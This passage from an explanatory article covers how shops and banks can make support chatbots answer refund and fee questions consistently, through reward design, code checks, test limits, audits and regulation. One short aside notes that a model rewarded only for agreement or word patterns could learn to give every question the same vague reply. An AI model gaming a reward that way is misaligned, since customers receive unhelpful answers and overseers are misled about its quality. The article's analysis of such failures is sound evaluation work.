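Rewarding similarity alone would push the model towards telling every customer that a refund is due. When the researchers had short correct answers, they added an accuracy score with equal weight, which would reverse the order here. A shop with an answer key should do the same. Even that wouldn't help if all 24 replies were wrong, because they would all earn the same reward, and in this kind of training the model learns only from differences in reward.

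The researchers argue that correct answers recur across wordings more often than invented ones, so rewarding agreement tends to favour correct answers. This is plausible when mistakes are random, but much less convincing when a model always counts the 30 days from the order date or keeps retrieving the same outdated page.

When there was no accuracy score, the researchers also added a small penalty for moving too far from the original model, which could otherwise learn to give every question the same vague reply. The study's warning sign is rising word overlap combined with falling judged agreement or accuracy. The shop would also need a model it can train. The researchers used eight A100 graphics processors.

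### Rewards for word patterns and for supported claims

*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) uses the same family of training methods with a different reward. The paper mentions warranty answers as a case where consistency matters, but its experiment covered job and investment advice. The researchers gave a small model pairs of questions that differed only in whether they described a man or a woman.

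Their reward compares the entropy of the two replies, a measure of how varied the words are:

entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all the different words)

Here p is a given word's share of the words in the reply. "Yes, a refund is due" and "No, a refund isn't due" each contain five different words, so they have the same entropy. The pair would get the best possible consistency score even though only one customer would get the refund.

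The results are also weak evidence of an improvement because, before training, the average difference between replies for men and women wasn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level for either jobs (p = 0.07) or investments (p = 0.16). Prabhune and colleagues acknowledge that entropy may miss aspects of consistency that users care about. For example, it doesn't measure whether a reply says the customer can get a refund.

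T-Tech's training is closer to what a shop needs because its reward checks facts. The company had thousands of replies by human operators, but a bot that imitated them would learn to state things it couldn't know. Only 74.8% of the 8,680 factual claims in those replies had full support in the documents and customer records available to the bot. T-Tech therefore used only the supported claims as targets:

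reward = min(1, precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage) + search bonus) × penalties

Precision measures how well the bot's retrieved evidence supports its claims, and coverage measures how many of the operator's supported claims the bot included. Without the bonus or penalties, a fully supported answer that covers none of the operator's supported claims earns 0.3. An answer that covers all of them earns 1 if it is fully supported, or 0.5 if its precision is 0.5. The penalties are for breaking response rules, missing what the customer wanted, or running too long.

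A judge model flagged 8.6% of the trained bot's answers for unsupported claims or broken rules, compared with 13.6% for a version trained to imitate a stronger model. But the trained bot addressed the customer's need less often, in 71.5% of cases versus 80.4%. In a live trial with about 17,500 conversations on each side, it closed 80.8% without a human, compared with 63.3% for T-Tech's old bot. Fewer customers came back within 48 hours, which suggests that it wasn't just closing conversations without helping. The trial compared two complete systems, so the improvement can't be attributed to the training alone.

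*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* doesn't test whether a chatbot gives the same answer to different wordings of a question, and the paper's reward wouldn't guarantee that it does. If one session retrieved "14 days" from the shop's terms and another retrieved "30 days" from the old help page, the evidence retrieved in each session would fully support its answer. If the documents agree, fewer false claims should still mean fewer conflicting answers.

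### Repairs that don't require training

Most shops will find it easier to change what surrounds the model:

| Repair | Cause it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One authoritative text per rule | Conflicting or outdated documents | Staff time, again after every policy change |
| Decision computed by ordinary code | A model that applies the rule differently each time | Programming and upkeep |
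| Approved wording | Amounts or conditions that change between replies | Review of each text, and stiffer replies |
| Stored answers | Repeat noise, or a gap in the policy | Checking that the facts match and the answer is still valid |
| Clarifying questions | Missing or ambiguous facts | An extra message, and customers who leave |
| Hand-off to staff | A policy with no clear answer | Staff time and a wait for the customer |

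Writing one authoritative text should usually come first, because the other repairs depend on knowing the rule. The shop should state the 14-day limit in one place and link to it from other pages instead of repeating it. As a rough guide to the effort, T-Tech took one working day to analyse a report of the gaps in a collection of about 47,000 tokens, and about five days to revise the documents. Building the customer-record tools took another week.

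New documents can bring the conflicts back. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026) used a judge model to compare each new passage with similar ones from other files and hold back conflicting text until a person resolved the conflict. In a test with contradictory revisions, the conflicting text reached the answering model for 18% of the affected questions instead of 85%. The reviewer had to settle 173 cases for 860 passages, and only seven of those cases were false alarms.

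The answers improved less, with accuracy on the affected questions rising from 61% to 63.5%, which could be chance. The check also missed 21% of the conflicting pairs it compared. Typically, the passages in a missed pair were identical except for one name or number, a difference the judge detected but classified as immaterial. A change from "14 days" to "30 days" is that kind of difference, so I would also have an ordinary program flag changed numbers.

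Code suits rules with clear inputs. For the headset, a short function can take the product type, the delivery date, whether the customer has opened it and whether it is faulty, then return "no refund" and the deadline. The same inputs give the same result, however the customer words the question. The function can't decide whether cut tape makes a box "opened", and if the model passes it the order date as the delivery date, the result will be wrong. Someone also has to update the function whenever the policy changes.

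Approved wording makes sense where a mistake is expensive, as with the shop's $900 installation refund. A program can fill the amount and date into a sentence the company has already checked. Similarly, when T-Tech's bot searches for a missing referral application, the tool it uses returns text that the bot must quote verbatim. But a bot can still pick the wrong text. T-Tech's old bot relied partly on prewritten answers, and reviewers found errors in 25.9% of its interactions, compared with 9.3% for the new one.

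When a chatbot stores an employee's answer to a policy question, that one decision can become a rule for everyone. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for cooperation between people and AI agents, gives an invented example of a personnel bot that has no answer on whether parental leave covers adoption. The bot asks the personnel team and saves the reply as a policy reference, so the next employee who asks gets the same answer without waiting. The protocol reports no measured benefit.

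For refunds, the program should store each answer with the facts that decided it and the policy version. If it reused answers based only on similar wording, a customer on day 10 could get the refusal meant for someone on day 20. Someone should also approve each answer before the program saves it, because otherwise it could keep repeating a random mistake.

If a customer gives only the purchase date, the bot should first look for the delivery date in the account. *EVA-Bench* takes this approach in its grading guide, which describes look-ups as needing few resources and states that a bot should use them to resolve ambiguity. The bot should ask the customer for a fact only if no record contains it and it could change the answer.

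The staff time needed for hand-offs depends mostly on how many there are. If the shop passes on 3% of the 900 customers who ask about opened items each month, and each hand-off takes ten minutes, staff spend 4.5 hours a month on them. Passing on all 900 would take 150 hours. Staff can also disagree with each other, so their decision should go into the policy or the stored answers.

### Why a check on actions is not enough

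*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents a "decision gate" that checks an agent's proposed changes to records before they happen. A language model first turns the written policy into code and yes-or-no questions. For each proposed change, the code checks the facts in the account, and a second model answers the questions that depend on the conversation. If the change fails the check, the agent gets feedback and can revise it.

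On the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*, the gate raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 50% to 72%. Code checks alone reached 68%, and the questions alone 57.1%. Each setup ran only once on 50 tasks, so the exact order may not hold, but the results are consistent with the case for using code where the rule is clear. The code checks also had bugs, including a function that read an error message as a customer record. One round of repairs cut their false alarms from 11.3% to 1.4% of correct record changes.

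Only record changes and hand-offs trigger a check, and "any other message is committed directly", so policy answers go unchecked. The wrong refusal to the owner of the unopened kettle would therefore get past this gate too.

The researchers count a message as a hand-off if it tells the customer that nothing more can be done. Their check on hand-offs looks for skipped troubleshooting steps, not for a false reason, and they used it only for the telephone company. They turned it off for the airline because it had flagged 26% of hand-offs in otherwise successful conversations.

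A shop could extend the idea to what the bot says. Whenever a draft mentions a decision, amount or deadline, a model would reduce it to an answer record, and a program would compare that record with the result of the refund function. For the kettle, the draft's record would contain "no" and "30 days from order", while the function would return "yes" and "30 days from delivery". The program could then send the draft back or replace it with approved wording.

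This adds a short delay and the price of a second model. For the airline gate, the researchers estimate that checking cost less than $0.002 per task with a small model that only picks from fixed answers, and about $0.01 to $0.02 with a commercial language model. Checking every policy answer would cost more because there would be more checks. The check would also miss some errors. If 12% of drafts were wrong and the check caught and corrected 90% of them, about 1% of customers would still get a wrong answer.

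## Deciding whether a bot is consistent enough, and checking it after release

Whether a 1% error rate is low enough depends on what the customers asked. If the shop's bot gives 1% of people the wrong closing time, a few of them make a wasted trip. If 40 customers a month ask about the $900 installation refund and the bot wrongly refuses 1% of them, about five people a year could lose $900 each.

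### Setting the limits

A company should write down its limits before it sees any test results. Afterwards it would be too easy to put them wherever the bot happens to pass. Here is one possible set, with invented numbers:

| | Opening hours and other general information | Fees, refunds and eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95% | 98% |
| Average pairwise agreement | 90% | 96% |
| Accuracy on the worst item | 85% | 95% |
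| Pairwise agreement on the worst item | 70% | 90% |

The agreement limits are roughly the squares of the accuracy limits. If 95% of the answers to a question are right, and all the right answers match, then at least 0.95², or about 90%, of pairs match. A bot that meets the accuracy limit will therefore usually meet the agreement limit too.

The agreement limit still matters when the policy allows hand-offs. If a bot grants a valid refund to 50 customers and passes 50 others with the same facts to a manager, both responses count as correct, so its accuracy is 100% but its agreement is 49.5%. Items without an answer key can have only an agreement limit. The accuracy limit is also needed, because a bot that is consistently wrong would pass the agreement limit.

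### A bot that passes on average and fails on one fee

Suppose a hotel tests its bot on 20 questions about fees, refunds and eligibility, asking each question in 100 sessions. The bot answers 13 questions correctly every time and gets six others wrong once each. On the last question, about the $40 fee for a late cancellation, it gives the right fee in 72 sessions, but says $25 in 20 and $60 in eight.

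| | Limit | Result | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 98% | 98.3% | Pass |
| Average pairwise agreement | 96% | 97.2% | Pass |
| Accuracy on the worst item | 95% | 72% | Fail |
| Pairwise agreement on the worst item | 90% | 56% | Fail |

The hotel shouldn't release this bot as it is. If 500 guests a month ask about the fee, about 100 will hear $25 and later get a bill for $15 more than they expected. Another 40 will hear $60, and some of them may keep a booking they would rather have cancelled. Chance can't explain 28 wrong answers in 100 from a bot that is normally right 95% of the time.

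The hotel could have ordinary code supply the fee, then run 100 new sessions on that question. It should also rerun the other 19 questions, because a repair can break something else. Or it could release the bot now and send questions about the cancellation fee to the front desk. Answering them at three minutes each would take staff 25 hours a month.

Passing results also need caution. To be 95% confident that the true accuracy on a question is at least 95%, the hotel can accept at most one wrong answer in 100, so the six questions with one error each barely pass.

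### Reliability profiles in finance

Banks may soon have a standard way to record limits like these. The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a short document for each AI agent that a financial institution uses. It would state how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls surround it. The sponsor is MLCommons, a non-profit.

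The profile would include "floors", pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere can't offset. The hotel's limit on its worst fee question is this kind of condition. The institution would set the floors before testing and run the tests repeatedly. It would report each measure separately, including consistency across equivalent inputs, instead of combining them into one score.

There are three levels of evidence. At the first, the institution describes the agent from its own documents and settings, without running it. At the second, the institution tests the agent, and at the third, an independent assessor tests it.

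The draft only partly covers what a bot tells customers. Its introduction contrasts agents with chatbots, because agents use tools to change things, but its list of possible uses in banking begins with customer-service chat. It classes messages to customers as "hard to reverse", a more serious category than closing an internal case, and its 55 controls include limits on the claims a bot makes to customers. It sets no separate tests for bots that speak on the telephone, and it leaves compliance with consumer law to other frameworks.

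A bank that wanted a minimum level of consistency for answers about its overdraft fee would have to set one itself. The draft's two worked examples are a coding agent and an agent that sorts financial crime alerts, and neither is allowed to contact customers. The draft also doesn't specify how many times to repeat a test. It takes its reliability measures from Rabanser and colleagues, so a bank that graded its test runs by account records could meet its minimum even if the chatbot told customers different fees.

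### When human staff are a fair comparison

Human staff contradict each other too, so a company could reasonably ask why its bot should meet a stricter standard. Canada has unusually good figures on how often staff are wrong. For the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors made 167 calls to the tax agency's telephone lines between February and May 2025 and asked general questions about taxes and benefits. They also checked a sample of 153 recorded calls from the public:

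| Subject | Auditors' questions: accurate | Recorded calls, general questions: accurate | Recorded calls, caller's own account: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

Accuracy depends heavily on which questions are asked. On individual taxes, agents were right 17% of the time when the auditors chose the general questions and 50% when the public did, although the second figure probably comes from only about ten calls. A company that tested its bot on easy questions and compared the result with the 17% would learn very little.

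It isn't obvious which column a refund bot should match, because a refund question usually needs both a rule and the customer's record. The account questions included application status and requests for copies of documents, while questions about eligibility rules counted as general.

The auditors also put six questions to the agency's chatbot, Charlie, which answered two correctly. Other public AI tools got five right. Two out of six is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 4% to 78%, so the test doesn't show whether Charlie was better or worse than the staff. Charlie was also rule-based, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), so its result is a poor guide to bots that run on language models.

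The agency upgraded Charlie to a generative version in November 2025 and reported about 90% accuracy in tests before release, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). Comparing that figure with the staff's 17% would be unfair because the agency ran the tests itself and there is no sign that it used the auditors' questions.

For a fair comparison, staff and bot need the same questions, facts and access to accounts. The staff shouldn't know the call is a test, and whoever codes the answers should apply the same rules to both. The Canadian test calls took 50 minutes on average, including 33 minutes of waiting, so 100 calls would take about 83 hours. The hotel could still make 20 calls about its cancellation fee.

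The Canadian audit measured how often answers were correct, but not how often repeated answers to the same question agreed. It found that 56% of the benefits questions were answered correctly. The published figures don't show how often two callers with the same question would get one right and one wrong answer, which could be anywhere from never to 49% of the time.

A human baseline helps in deciding whether a bot would improve on the present service. The baseline should include people who never reach anyone, since the Canadian agency diverted 8.6 million calls to automated services in a year without offering an agent. But a human baseline is a weak argument for relaxing the limit on a fee that a few lines of code could get right every time. A bot's mistake can also reach everyone who asks, rather than only the people one employee speaks to.

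### Checks after release

The easiest check is to keep asking the test questions. The hotel could run five sessions a week on each of its 20 questions about money. If accuracy on one of them fell from 99% to 70%, five sessions would include at least one wrong answer 83% of the time. But even a bot that is right 99% of the time will give about one wrong answer in each week's 100 sessions. When a wrong answer appears, the hotel should run 20 more sessions on that question before it changes anything.

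Real conversations can reveal conflicts that the test questions miss. A program can reduce each reply in the logs to an answer record, attach the deciding facts from the customer's account, and group the replies by rule. It then looks for customers who got different decisions despite being on the same side of every deadline and condition. Some of these conflicts will be false alarms, because the logs may lack a deciding fact, such as whether a customer had opened the box. Customers who come back within a few days are a good place to start, since some may be asking again because they didn't trust the first answer.

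A random sample of answers is enough for a good estimate of a chatbot's accuracy. The Canadian agency said it couldn't confirm its new chatbot's accuracy in real use without reviewing every interaction, according to iPhone in Canada. But if reviewers checked 400 randomly chosen answers and found 90% right, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±3 percentage points, however many questions the bot had answered.

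Someone also has to check the reviewers. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada re-examined a sample of business tax calls. The agency's evaluators had rated every one accurate and complete, but the auditors found that 90% were accurate and only 50% were complete. A second person could recheck some of the hotel's reviewed replies without seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

Some changes call for more than the weekly questions:

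| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Every item, with its rewordings and simulated customers |
| New instructions for the bot | Every item about fees, refunds and eligibility |
| Changed policy | Every item that involves the clause, after updating the answer keys |
| New or edited documents | Items on the same subject, after a search for conflicting text |

In their draft, Hsu and colleagues similarly sort changes into those that cancel a profile, those that need a partial retest, and those that have no effect. Their two example profiles expire after a month even if nobody knowingly changes anything. A fixed expiry date makes sense for a support bot whose provider can update the model without notice.

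Adding documents to a chatbot's sources can make earlier test results out of date. In October 2025, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the agency planned to expand its generative chatbot's sources from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000 by early November. Any new page could contradict an old one, so tests on the smaller collection would be weak evidence of how consistently the chatbot answers from the larger one.

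A policy change can also leave two correct answers to the same question. If the shop shortens its refund window on 1 June, a customer whose kettle arrived on 20 May may keep the old terms. The test then needs one question about a delivery before 1 June and one about a delivery on or after that date.

Once a company finds a wrong answer, it should trace the customers who received it, because fixing the bot doesn't help them. The Canadian auditors found that the agency hadn't corrected the misinformation given to a caller, even after its own evaluation had identified the error. In the shop's case, the kettle's owner was wrongly told on day 26 that it was too late for a refund. The shop may not find the error until day 40, so it has to reopen the refund window for that customer as well as apologize and explain the correct rule.

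Frequent checks keep this work small. If the hotel's bot starts giving the wrong cancellation fee to 28% of the guests who ask, the problem will affect about 32 guests if it is found after a week and 140 if it is found after a month. The hotel can let those who were told $25 pay that amount, and offer those who were told $60 another chance to cancel.

### Courts and regulators in 2025 and 2026

The standard reference is still *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a tribunal made an airline pay for its chatbot's false statement about a discount. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (July 2026) still traces companies' legal exposure to that case. The 2025 and 2026 texts most directly relevant to support bots come from regulators.

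In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. It advises businesses to test the agent before release, have an experienced person regularly review its exchanges with customers, and fix problems quickly. For refunds, the reviewer should check that the agent's decisions account for differences in time limits and amounts due.

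The CMA's guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the consumer law behind it is. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to order compensation and fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

One of the authority's examples comes close to describing inconsistency. In it, a refund agent is "not always taking into account your extended returns policy", and the authority tells the business to refine its prompts and workflows quickly. Such an agent will treat customers with the same facts differently. But the authority presents this as a failure to apply the policy and doesn't ask businesses to compare what different customers were told. Refining the prompts may also not fix the problem if the cause is an outdated help page.

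On 20 October 2026, New York City proposed a rule that is mainly about helping customers reach a person. Sundaram reports that the Mamdani administration calls it the first of its kind in the country. Businesses would have to provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner" and avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information. Gold (2026) reports in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* that if the bot can't do what a customer asks, the business would have to connect the customer to a human quickly.

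The city would also treat using a chatbot without clearly disclosing it at the start as a deceptive trade practice, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. A business with no proper route to a human would be presumed to be acting deceptively, though it could try to rebut this. It would also have to count interactions with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours, according to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*. That count could help a company find conflicting answers, but only if it also compared what the bot had told each customer each time.

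American banks have less official guidance. Hsu and colleagues note that in April 2026 the federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on managing model risk and referred banks to their broader risk-management practices.

None of the provisions described here makes it an offence in itself to give two customers different answers. The New York City Comptroller criticised the MyCity bot's inconsistent replies, but that was in an audit of a city service, not a rule for companies. Laws against misleading customers still cover many conflicting answers indirectly, because if the policy is clear and two customers with the same facts are told "yes" and "no", one of them has been told something false. These laws help much less when the policy supports either answer, as it does for the kettle with the cut tape, because the customer who is told "no" may not have been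 told anything false.
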